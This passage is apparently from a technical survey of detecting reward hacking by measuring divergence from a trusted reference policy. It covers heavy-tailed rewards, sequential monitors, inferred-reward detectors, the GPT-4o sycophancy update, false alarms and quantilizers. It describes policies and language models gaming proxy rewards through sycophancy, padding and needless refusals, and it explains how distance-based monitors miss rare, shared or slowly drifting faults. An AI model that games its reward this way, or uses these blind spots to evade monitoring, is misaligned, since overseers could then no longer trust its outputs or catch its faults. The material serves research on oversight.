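A small KL divergence does not always limit the gain in proxy reward, even for single replies. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed*, as financial returns often are, if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-st}$ with $s>0$. If the starting model's replies have heavy-tailed proxy rewards, then for any target reward, however high, and any divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence.

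Such a policy copies the starting model nearly all the time and occasionally writes a reply with an enormous error in its favour. Suppose that ordinary replies earn 0 on average and that the starting model writes a flawed reply worth $t$ with probability $q$. The new policy writes it with a larger probability $p$, which gains it about $pt$. The divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

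and Kwa and colleagues approximate it by the first term when $p$ is small but much larger than $q$. In the table, $p$ is always $10/t$, so the policy gains about 10 points of proxy reward in every row.

| Reward of the flawed reply, $t$ | Share of replies, $p$ | KL with a heavy tail, $q=1/t^3$ | KL with a light tail, $q=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 9.94 |
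| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the light tail, the gain requires a divergence of almost 10 nats, however the policy obtains it. With the heavy tail, replies with enormous rewards are not so rare under the starting model, so making them slightly more common adds almost no divergence. Replacing 10 with 1,000 in the definition of $p$ would give a gain of 1,000, and the divergence would still approach zero as $t$ grows.

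This gain may include no true reward. If the flawed replies are no better than ordinary ones, the average true reward stays the same or falls slightly. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence approaches zero ends up with no more true reward than the starting model. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

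The average hides a signal that is obvious in individual replies. In the third row, the trained model is a billion times as likely as the starting model to write the flawed reply. That is a log-ratio of 20.7 nats, while the average is 0.02. A monitor that also recorded the largest log-ratio would detect the first such reply, much as the range detected the few decisive days in the pandemic simulator.

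Another remedy is to use a divergence that gives more weight to large ratios. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the *Rényi divergence* keeps the gain in proxy reward bounded for a class of heavy tails. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, it rises from 9.2 nats in the first row to 18.4 in the last, while the KL divergence falls nearly to zero. The theorem covers tails that fall like $e^{-\sqrt t}$ but not power laws such as $1/t^3$, so the table only illustrates the idea. In the paper's experiments, Rényi penalties of higher order also restrained extreme proxy rewards better than KL did.

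The available evidence suggests that real reward models mostly don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 replies written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its replies would be 13.35 nats away from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 points.

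Two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Light tails also don't rule out ordinary reward gaming. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, so that the replies a reward model overrates most tend to be worse in other respects.

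### A distance without a direction

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes the broader criticism that KL divergence treats all deviations alike. Suppose a trained model differs from its starting model only in opening 30% of its replies with flattery instead of 10%. The divergence is 0.15 nats per reply. Another model differs only in using bullet points in 90% of its replies instead of 30%, and its divergence is 0.79 nats. A detector based on KL would score the change in bullet points about five times as high as the change in flattery. According to the survey, policies routinely over-optimise their reward models even under strict KL limits. It describes KL tracking as a lightweight way to notice a global shift in a model's output.

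Staying close to the starting model prevents some damage. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one as the true reward. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians over five runs, and the chi-squared runs varied less. However, the detection test in the first version of their paper covered only the simulators, so there is no AUROC for language models.

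A better reward can make the KL penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model fine-tuned not to overrate unfamiliar replies. A policy trained with the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but a policy trained with the pessimistic version did better without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that steers training towards policies for which the reward model is more accurate. This method beat a KL penalty in experiments with learned rewards, rule-based mathematics rewards and language-model judges.

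Both results suggest that KL divergence is a rough substitute for a more useful quantity, the reward's accuracy on the policy's current replies. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for gaming inside a specially designed reward model, where they found that gamed replies are outliers compared with the starting model's replies.

### How many replies a monitor needs

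The KL divergence also determines how quickly an observer can distinguish two models by their output. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a monitor that reads replies one at a time to check whether they still come from the reference model.

To compare the reference model $\pi_0$ with a specific alternative $\pi_1$, the monitor keeps a running total, adding $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, summed over the tokens, after each reply. It raises the alarm when the total reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. This is the *sequential probability ratio test*. If the replies come from the reference model, the product of the likelihood ratios has an expected value of at most 1 after any number of replies, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The monitor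 can therefore check after every reply indefinitely, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test would eventually produce a false alarm.

If the replies come from the alternative, each adds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)$ to the total on average. No test that keeps to the same false-alarm limit and is certain to detect the alternative eventually can have an expected detection time below

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_0)}.$$

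For a divergence of 0.05 nats per reply and a false-alarm limit of 1%, detection takes $4.605/0.05$, or about 92 replies. Relaxing the limit to 5% reduces the number to 60. Halving the divergence doubles the number of replies needed, so subtle changes take many replies to detect, while a stricter false-alarm limit adds relatively few.

The real wait can be much longer than the formula gives when the evidence is concentrated in a few replies. The third heavy-tailed policy in the earlier table has a divergence of 0.02 nats, so the formula gives a wait of about 230 replies at a 1% limit. But that policy writes its flawed reply only once in 1,000 replies, and its other replies provide no evidence against it, so a monitor would wait about 1,000 replies on average.

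Harris and colleagues tried the test in a simulated audit of a company that charges by the token and advertises an openly available model, but secretly modifies it to write longer replies. They trained the modified versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B themselves, using a single prompt ("Once upon a time"). The monitor was given the original model and the suspected incentive, but not the modified model. It trained its own model to write longer replies and used that as the alternative.

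The table compares this monitor with one that has access to the modified model and one that spreads its bets over a grid of candidate models. Each cell gives the average number of replies before the alarm, over 100 trials, followed by the false-alarm rate, which was meant to be at most 5%. The margin is a training setting. For Llama, every test needed fewer replies at larger margins.

| Model and margin | Has the modified model | Trained its own | Grid of candidates |
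|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00, 0% | 1.08, 0% | 1.02, 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49, 4% | 6.61, 6% | 20.36, 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89, 3% | 5.31, 1% | 9.47, 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75, 4% | 4.40, 3% | 6.23, 9% |

The monitor that trained its own model needed fewer than seven replies in every case. With so few trials, its highest false-alarm rate of 6% is compatible with the 5% limit, but the grid's 20% is too high to be. The changes were large, however. By the formula, an average detection time of 2.49 replies at a 5% limit implies a divergence of at least 1.2 nats per reply, more than twenty times the 0.05 in the example above.

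Naming an alternative also gives the test a direction, which plain KL lacks. If the replies really come from some third model $P$, the total grows on average by

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|\pi_1)$$

per reply. A model that is 0.5 nats from the reference and 0.3 from the alternative adds 0.2 nats per reply, and the test takes at least 23 replies at a 1% limit. If the model has changed in some other way and is 0.8 nats from the alternative, the total falls by 0.3 nats per reply, and the alarm will probably never sound. A monitor looking for padding will therefore tend to ignore a change in formatting, but it will also miss kinds of gaming that nobody thought to train an alternative for.

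### Inferring what the training rewarded

A different way to use the log-ratio is to ask what reward would explain it. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So if training came close to that best policy, the log-ratio shows, up to scale, which replies the training rewarded. The KL divergence averages this information into one number. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, instead break it down into parts that a person can inspect.

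Beigi and colleagues' method needs only samples from the two models. For each prompt, they give a new network one reply from the trained model and four from the baseline, and train it to score the trained model's reply highest. The network resembles the discriminator that estimates occupancy divergence, and its scores serve as the inferred reward. To check these scores, they trained models on five known reward models. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the known ones.

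A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the inferred reward into contributions from many features. Beigi and colleagues select the features whose contributions on replies known to be gamed are at least two standard deviations above their normal level. For a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 such features, including needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The detector scores a reply by adding up the contributions of the selected features.

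The next table shows AUROCs for telling gamed replies from others. Each case is a single reply, whereas the simulator tests used whole policies. The simple rule is a heuristic, such as reply length, and differs by row.

| Kind of gaming | Proxy reward | Simple rule | Selected features of inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate over-optimisation | 72% | 58% | 91% |
| Excessive length | 68% | 79% | 88% |
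| Needless refusals | 71% | 63% | 86% |

The comparison omits the most relevant alternative for a distance-based alarm, the log-ratio of each reply. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from comparing with the baseline model and how much from using labelled examples to select features. The abstract also claims a precision above 90%, but the detection results don't report precision at any threshold.

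Beigi and colleagues estimate that the method needs 100 to 500 labeled examples of gamed replies of the relevant kind, and they acknowledge that this limits its use against gaming that nobody has anticipated. A plain distance measure needs no such examples. Without labels, an auditor could still read through the features that contribute most to the inferred reward and look for ones that no developer would have wanted.

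### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

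Before the release, OpenAI ran test sets for ability and behaviour, did safety evaluations, had expert testers use the new model, and trialled it with a small number of users. The test set results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model based on the user trials. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so they were unlikely to expose a flaw in that signal.

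In its account, OpenAI mentions no divergence measure among its checks or planned improvements. OpenAI did compare the model with the previous one, but through users' preferences and testers' impressions that the tone had changed.

Measuring the divergence would probably not have shown whether the update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Every update is supposed to change the model, and OpenAI had released five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. At ChatGPT's scale, a sequential test would confirm almost immediately that the output had changed, which OpenAI already knew. The divergence would have been useful only if it was unusually large compared with earlier updates, and a shift towards agreement may increase it less than a change of format does. A test for a specific kind of change is more promising. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, so it could have trained a deliberately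 sycophantic model and checked whether the candidate's replies resembled that model's more than the previous version's. It chose a more direct remedy, adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and allowing behaviour problems to block a launch.

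## Benign novelty and false alarms

Developers train a new policy to outperform the trusted one, which is only acceptable. A better policy must behave differently somewhere, and a distance-based detector counts that difference as a warning sign. *Benign novelty* is behaviour that differs from the trusted policy's but is harmless or better. When Pan and colleagues proposed their detection task, they asked for a low false positive rate in benign cases as well as a timely alarm.

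### Distance has no sign

A distance measures how much two policies differ, regardless of which is better. In Pan and colleagues' version of the insulin simulator, the proxy reward measures health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who has trouble paying. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, their treatment cost more, so it counts as misaligned. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the proxy and true rewards, so under their definitions the same change in dosing would be an improvement. The larger networks' policies would be the same distance from a given trusted policy in both versions.

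An improved policy also can't be arbitrarily close to the trusted policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' returns differ by at most half the L1 distance between their occupancy measures, so raising the return by 0.1 requires an L1 distance of at least 0.2. In the example of the car waiting on the ramp, the trusted policy merges with probability 0.1 per step and earns 0.908, while a policy that always merges at once earns 0.99. On the ramp, the squared Hellinger distance from the trusted policy is 0.68 for the policy that merges at once and 0.04 for the bad policy that hardly ever merges. A detector based on this distance would rate the better policy about 16 times as suspicious as the bad one.

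With a threshold that divides near from far, there are four cases.

| | Acceptable or better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Near the reference | A traffic policy trained with an occupancy penalty, which stays close to human driving and shortens commutes | A car on a cliff road whose actions change slightly, with disastrous results |
| Far from the reference | A strong move in the board game Go that a human player would almost never choose | A racing boat that circles the same targets and never finishes the course |

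The cliff road example comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, and "near" in that example refers to actions. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the boat, which comes from the computer game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish quickly but also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A detector classifies the boat and the traffic policy correctly, but it misses the car on the cliff road and raises a false alarm about the Go move. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error risks more of the other.

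Training on a single proxy reward can produce both benign novelty and reward gaming. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks manoeuvred more skilfully, survived much longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some networks instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued. Both the skilful networks and those exploiting the bug survived for a long time while shooting little, as the proxy rewarded.

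### The tomato grid

Laidlaw and colleagues compare three policies in a small version of the tomato-watering grid. The safe policy waters tomatoes adequately, the desired policy waters them better, and the gaming policy goes to the sprinkler. The desired policy is farther from the safe policy than the gaming policy is when measured by KL divergence between action distributions, but closer when measured by distance between occupancy measures.

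A smaller grid with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Eight tomatoes form a ring around a sprinkler. From a tomato, the safe policy steps to the sprinkler with probability 0.1%, and otherwise moves clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. From the sprinkler, it returns to a random tomato with probability 10% per step. The desired policy always moves clockwise, so it reaches each tomato once every eight steps, while the safe policy wanders and leaves some tomatoes dry for long periods. The gaming policy is the same as the safe one, except that it leaves the sprinkler with probability 0.01% per step instead of 10%.

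| Long-run figure | Desired policy | Gaming policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the sprinkler (safe policy: 1%) | 0% | 91% |
| Average action KL from the safe policy | 0.694 nats | 0.095 nats |
| KL between the squares visited | 0.010 nats | 3.89 nats |
| KL between squares and actions together | 0.704 nats | 3.99 nats |

The desired policy takes a different action from the safe policy at nearly every step but spends its time on almost the same squares. The gaming policy differs in one decision, which keeps it at the sprinkler. Comparing actions makes the desired policy look about seven times as suspicious as the gaming policy, while comparing squares makes the desired policy look almost identical to the safe one.

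The last row is the sum of the two above it, as it always is for KL divergence. The KL divergence between state-action occupancies is therefore at least as large as the average action divergence under the new policy, and it includes every harmless difference in how the policy acts. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest comparing only states when the true reward depends only on the state, to avoid penalising changes unnecessarily.

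False alarms also depend on how the state is defined. In the miniature, the state is only the agent's position. If it also included which tomatoes were wet, the desired policy's success would raise its anomaly score, because it would spend much of its time in states with many wet tomatoes, which the safe policy seldom reaches.

Occupancy distance did less well in another tomato-watering experiment. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a strength of occupancy KL penalty that would rank the ideal policy above both a frozen safe policy and a gaming one. No strength did so in any of their runs.

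Sometimes no penalty strength ranks the ideal policy above both the safe policy and the gaming policy, even if the gaming policy is much farther away. Suppose the ideal policy gains 1 point of proxy reward over the safe policy at a distance of 0.2, and the gaming policy gains 10 points at a distance of 1. The ideal policy outranks the safe one only if the penalty strength is below $1/0.2=5$, but it outranks the gaming policy only if the strength is above $(10-1)/(1-0.2)=11.25$. In general, a suitable strength exists only when the ideal policy gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the gaming policy does. An alarm can still work when no penalty strength does, since any threshold between 0.2 and 1 would separate the ideal and gaming policies in this example.

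### Move 37

The Go move in the table of four cases comes from a March 2016 match in Seoul, where Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. According to Google's introductory post, *AlphaGo*, the program's neural networks trained on 30 million moves from human games. In the second game, AlphaGo played the move, now known as move 37, which Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, according to Google DeepMind (2026), but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

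Nobody ran a distance-based detector on the game, but its scores are easy to calculate. Suppose the trusted policy imitates human players and gives the move a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the new policy is certain to play it. The KL divergence for that position is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.99 out of 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is within 0.1% of its maximum. A terrible move with the same probabilities under both policies would get the same scores.

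Every game of Go ends with a true reward, so the result could vindicate Move 37. An operator who needs a trusted policy because the true reward is unavailable would have had only the commentators' first impression to judge the move by. But Move 37 is famous because it worked, so it can't show how often rare moves are good.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 5% of an operator's new policies game the reward, and a detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the acceptable ones. Out of 1,000 policies, 50 game the reward and 950 are acceptable. The detector flags 40 of the first group and 190 of the second, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17%, are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the detection rate held at 80%.

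| Share of policies gaming | False positive rate | Flags per 1,000 policies | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 500 | 80% |
| 5% | 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 88 | 46% |
| 5% | 1% | 50 | 81% |
| 1% | 20% | 206 | 4% |
| 1% | 1% | 18 | 45% |

Between 30% and 75% of the policies in Polynomaly's subtasks are problematic. With a 20% false positive rate, between 63% and 92% of this detector's flags on those subtasks would be correct. A benchmark with such a high share of problematic policies can therefore make a detector seem far more useful than it would be where gaming is rare.

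A flagged policy's 17% chance of gaming may still justify a check. The chance was 5% before the flag, and it is 1.3% among the 770 policies that the detector does not flag. If a check always finds gaming when it is present, checking a flagged policy is worthwhile whenever the harm prevented by catching gaming is more than about six times the cost of the check.

Automatic responses are harder to justify. If the system replaces every flagged policy with the trusted one, it discards 190 acceptable policies to stop 40 gaming ones. The detector flags the acceptable policies that have changed most, so those 190 are likely to include any large improvements, along with some policies that merely have odd habits. Opryshko and colleagues tested, in three simulated-robot tasks, the extreme case of refusing all further change. A policy frozen after initial training did substantially worse than their method,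 which kept learning but screened new experience for signs of gaming.

### Requiring a gain in proxy reward

An operator who can measure the proxy could ignore any distant policy whose proxy reward is no higher than the trusted policy's. Barring measurement error, the operator would never ignore a reward-gaming policy under this rule, as Laidlaw and colleagues define reward gaming for their detection test, because their definition requires a higher proxy reward than the trusted policy's. If half of the 190 false alarms in the example came from policies with no proxy gain, removing them would raise the share of flags that are correct from 17% to 30%.

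The rule would remove false alarms about changes that affect neither reward. It would still flag most real improvements, because a sensible proxy usually rises when the true reward does. It would also fail to flag a policy that has become worse on both rewards, although the operator would notice the fall in proxy reward anyway.

In the theory for correlated proxies, a larger proxy gain at a fixed chi-squared divergence raises the guaranteed minimum gain in true reward. The theory therefore does not support treating a larger proxy gain as more suspicious. Proxy gain is useful as a condition for raising an alarm, but it is less clear that it belongs in the anomaly score.

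This remedy is still a proposal. Neither the Polynomaly detectors nor those of Laidlaw and colleagues use the proxy reward in their scores.

### Comparing outcomes

Comparing the states that policies visit has the best experimental support, which comes from the detection test by Laidlaw and colleagues. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar suggestion for training. It argues that an update should change the distribution of outcomes as little as possible, which isn't quite the same goal as keeping the distribution of actions similar. The post doesn't test this idea.

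A detector that compares outcomes can avoid flagging a new route to a familiar result, such as walking round the tomatoes in one direction. It still measures a divergence when a policy gets a better result, because a higher return requires a different occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward. Counting how many of these the detector flags would directly test how it handles benign novelty, but the published AUROCs don't show them separately.

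Divergence from a trusted reference policy doesn't show whether a change is for the better, but a prediction of the change's effect on outcomes would. Opryshko and colleagues make this prediction during training for each new experience that brings an unexpected reward. Their method trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the experience and one without it, and estimates each copy's return using a reward model and a value estimate that the agent has already learned. The agent keeps the experience unless including it lowers the estimated return.

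A small game tested whether the method would reject harmless novelty. The agent earns reward by moving a box upwards. In one version, pressing a new tile earns 5 extra points, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. In another, the agent can collect the same 5 points without interfering with the box. The method blocked the reward gaming in the first version. In the second, it accepted every new experience and found the same policy as an agent trained on the true reward.

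They also prove a limit on false alarms. If the estimated return is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the method never rejects an experience whose inclusion would raise the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. It may still reject experiences that bring smaller improvements, and they acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ isn't guaranteed to be small. The method is a safeguard during training, so these results don't measure how well it would judge a finished policy.

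### Asking people to review disagreements

A detector based on action distances already computes a distance for each state it samples, so it could show reviewers the states with the largest distances and what the flagged policy and the reference policy would each do there. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90% of gaming policies and 90% of acceptable ones. Of the 230 flagged policies in the example, they would confirm 36 of the 40 gaming policies and wrongly confirm 19 of the 190 acceptable ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 17% to 65%.

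The 90% figure is optimistic if the reviewer sees only isolated states. Move 37 looked wrong to professionals at first, and its value took about a hundred moves to become clear. Bad behaviour can also look harmless in a single state, such as a moment of waiting on the ramp. Reviewers would need to see what happened afterwards, which takes more time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a related method in which humans compare whole rollouts, but those comparisons correct the proxy during training. Reviewing the states where the policies disagree most, to separate true alarms from false ones, remains a proposal.

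### Calibrating on several good policies

A single trusted policy, as used in Polynomaly, doesn't show how much acceptable policies normally differ. An operator with several more known-good policies could measure how far each is from the trusted one and raise an alarm only when a new policy is farther away than all of them. If the known-good policies and a new acceptable policy come from the same process, each is equally likely to be the farthest from the trusted one. With $m$ additional known-good policies, the average false positive rate is then at most $1/(m+1)$.

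Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires 19 known-good policies, and a rate of at most 1% requires 99. Polynomaly's subtasks each have between 3 and 16 acceptable policies, which would only guarantee maximum rates between 25% and 6%.

A threshold this strict can also miss most reward-gaming policies. In the COVID subtask, the range detector would catch only one of the six problematic policies. But in the bottleneck subtask, a detector using either mean would catch seven of nine.

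An operator could also measure each new policy's distance from the nearest of several good policies. This would stop the detector from flagging a sound strategy merely because it differs from one reference, but it would give a gaming policy more references to resemble.

Neither form of calibration seems to have a published test on gaming policies. The guarantee about false alarms holds only if new acceptable policies resemble those in the calibration set. A policy that finds a better strategy than any in that set breaks this assumption, and the detector may flag it no matter how many known-good policies the operator has collected.

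## Where a trustworthy reference comes from, and what can be done without one

Distance from a reference policy helps detect reward gaming only if the reference is trustworthy. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*, requires the reference to perform reasonably well and not game its reward. Someone has to establish both, usually without being able to measure the true reward whenever they want.

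### Who vouches for the reference

Polynomaly's trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks trained on the same flawed proxies as the policies under test. The researchers trust them because of their measured true reward. Such a reference takes little extra work, since designers usually train small networks anyway. But it may have a mild form of the proxy's fault. On the ramp, small networks probably merged because they were too limited to find the trick of stopping, and nothing in their reward would have discouraged stopping.

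Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and insulin references are clones, meaning networks trained to predict another controller's recorded actions. The traffic reference imitates an established driving model, and the insulin reference imitates a controller tuned by the insulin simulator's designers. Specialists in driving and diabetes who had nothing to do with the proxy vouch for the original controllers, so the references are less likely to share the proxy's fault. However, the specialists' approval doesn't extend to the clones. Even a model that imitates human drivers accurately will imitate the habits that cause traffic jams.

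Recorded human decisions, such as the government strategies behind the pandemic reference, are a third source. A government's choice of strategy shows that the strategy was politically possible, but not that it worked. A network trained on pooled records can also behave in ways that nobody chose. If one government tightened its rules early and another waited, a network that imitates both may tighten on random days. The pandemic reference's losses are 4.6 times those of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with about 2.5 times for the traffic reference and 1.7 times for the insulin reference.

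For a language model, the developer vouches for the starting model based on its test results. That model learned mainly by predicting text written by people, which includes flattery, bluffing and careless code. Training on the reward under test can amplify these habits, even though they did not come from that reward.

### A poor reference

If the reference policy is poor, a detector flags many improvements and a penalty prevents them. The certificate for correlated proxies doesn't solve this problem, because it guarantees only that a policy outperforms its reference. Weakening the penalty doesn't solve it either, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, because the policy can then exploit the proxy.

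They tested this in the same four kinds of simulator, mostly with weaker references than Laidlaw and colleagues had used. For three simulators, they tried KL and the square root of the chi-squared divergence, each on states alone and on states with actions, at seven strengths. This gave 28 settings per simulator, each run with three random seeds. For the pandemic simulator, they used the best setting from Laidlaw and colleagues.

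| Simulator | Reference | KL strengths tried | Root chi-squared strengths tried | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | Waters three of nine tomatoes | 0.008 to 0.8 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | KL, states and actions |
| Traffic | Clone of a few driving demonstrations | 0.00005 to 0.005 | 0.000002 to 0.0002 | KL, states and actions, 0.005 |
| Glucose | Clone of a handful of controller demonstrations | 0.0015 to 0.15 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | KL, states and actions, 0.06 |
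| Pandemic | Clone of government strategies | Not searched | Not searched | KL, states only, 0.06 |

They chose the best settings by looking at the true reward. Even so, they conclude that the references were too weak for any of these penalties to succeed, and repairing the proxy worked better. The traffic result is a little less certain than the others because the best KL strength was the strongest they tried, so a stronger one might have done better.

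The pandemic comparison uses the same reference as Laidlaw and colleagues, so it doesn't really test a weaker one. Their best KL penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between that reference and a policy trained on the true reward. A reference good enough to prevent a disaster can still keep a policy from achieving most of the possible improvement.

The repair method uses its reference differently. It pairs the reference's rollouts with another policy's and corrects the proxy using comparisons between them. In the experiments, a program rather than people judged each pair, choosing at random but favouring the rollout with more true reward. After two rounds, the method beat every alternative in three simulators and tied with one alternative in the traffic simulator. The two rounds together took 722 comparisons for the tomato grid, 722 for traffic, 3,042 for glucose and 12,482 for the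 pandemic. These are large numbers for human reviewers, but they come from pairing every rollout of one policy with every rollout of the other. Each pandemic round used only 79 rollouts per policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then replaced the reference with a randomly initialised network, and the results hardly changed. Their explanation is that the reference only has to cover different states and actions from the policy that exploits the proxy. A judgement between two rollouts specifies which is better, so even a bad reference provides useful contrast, whereas an operator would learn almost nothing from a policy's distance from a random network.

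A weak reference can still stop the repair too early. If the new policy is better than the reference and the proxy ranks the two correctly, further comparisons between them will match the proxy's ranking. The method then stops correcting the proxy, even if the new policy is not yet the best possible.

### A shared fault, and drift

If the reference and the new policy game the reward in the same way, comparing them won't reveal it. Suppose a reference model flatters the user in 20% of its replies and a new model does so in 25%, with no other difference. The KL divergence is 0.007 nats per reply. If the reference flattered in only 2% of replies, the same new model would have a divergence of 0.43 nats, nearly 60 times as much. The risk is highest when the two policies learned from the same proxy, or when one is the starting point for the other.

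An operator can also create a shared fault gradually by making each approved policy the reference for the next one. This avoids flagging later policies for improvements already accepted, but it can let a slow drift go undetected. Suppose the first model flatters in 10% of replies and each of eight updates adds five percentage points, bringing the rate to 50%. The largest divergence between successive models is 0.012 nats, so an alarm set at 0.02 never goes off. The divergence between the last model and the first is 0.51 nats, about 25 times the threshold.

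Measuring each new policy's distance from the original reference, as well as from its predecessor, would expose this drift. But legitimate improvements accumulate too, so the distance from the original grows even when nothing is wrong. Someone would have to repeat the full judgement of true reward from time to time, instead of approving each policy by comparing it with its predecessor.

Updating a poor reference policy doesn't reliably fix it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two methods that learned or corrected a reward from comparisons while penalising divergence from the reference, and found that replacing the reference each round with the previous round's policy brought no substantial improvement.

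### Quantilizers

These problems do not rule out a guarantee relative to the reference. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one in her work on quantilizers. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* instead starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the trading plans that human traders would choose. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities.

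Let $P_0(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Keeping only the top fraction and rescaling it can multiply a probability by at most $1/q$, so for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$Q(a)\le\frac{P_0(a)}{q}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a P_0(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose one human trading plan in a million causes a crash. In the worst case, every plan that causes a crash is profitable enough to rank in the top tenth. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ then causes a crash ten times in a million. The designer doesn't need to describe a crash, or even know that crashes are a danger. According to the forum page *explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best possible approach for a designer who knows only that the base policy's expected cost is limited.

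According to the page, drawing $N$ actions from the base distribution and taking the best is easier and almost as good. No action can then become more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

A quantilizer limits how many times likelier any action can be than under the trusted policy, whereas a limit on KL divergence constrains only the average log-ratio. One of the heavy-tailed language models described earlier wrote a flawed reply a billion times as often as its starting model, at a divergence of only 0.02 nats. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ could write it at most ten times as often. An operator could apply the same limit as an alarm, flagging any policy that makes some action more than ten times as likely as the trusted policy does. That alarm would catch the flawed reply, but it would also flag good actions that the trusted policy rarely takes, such as AlphaGo's move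 37.

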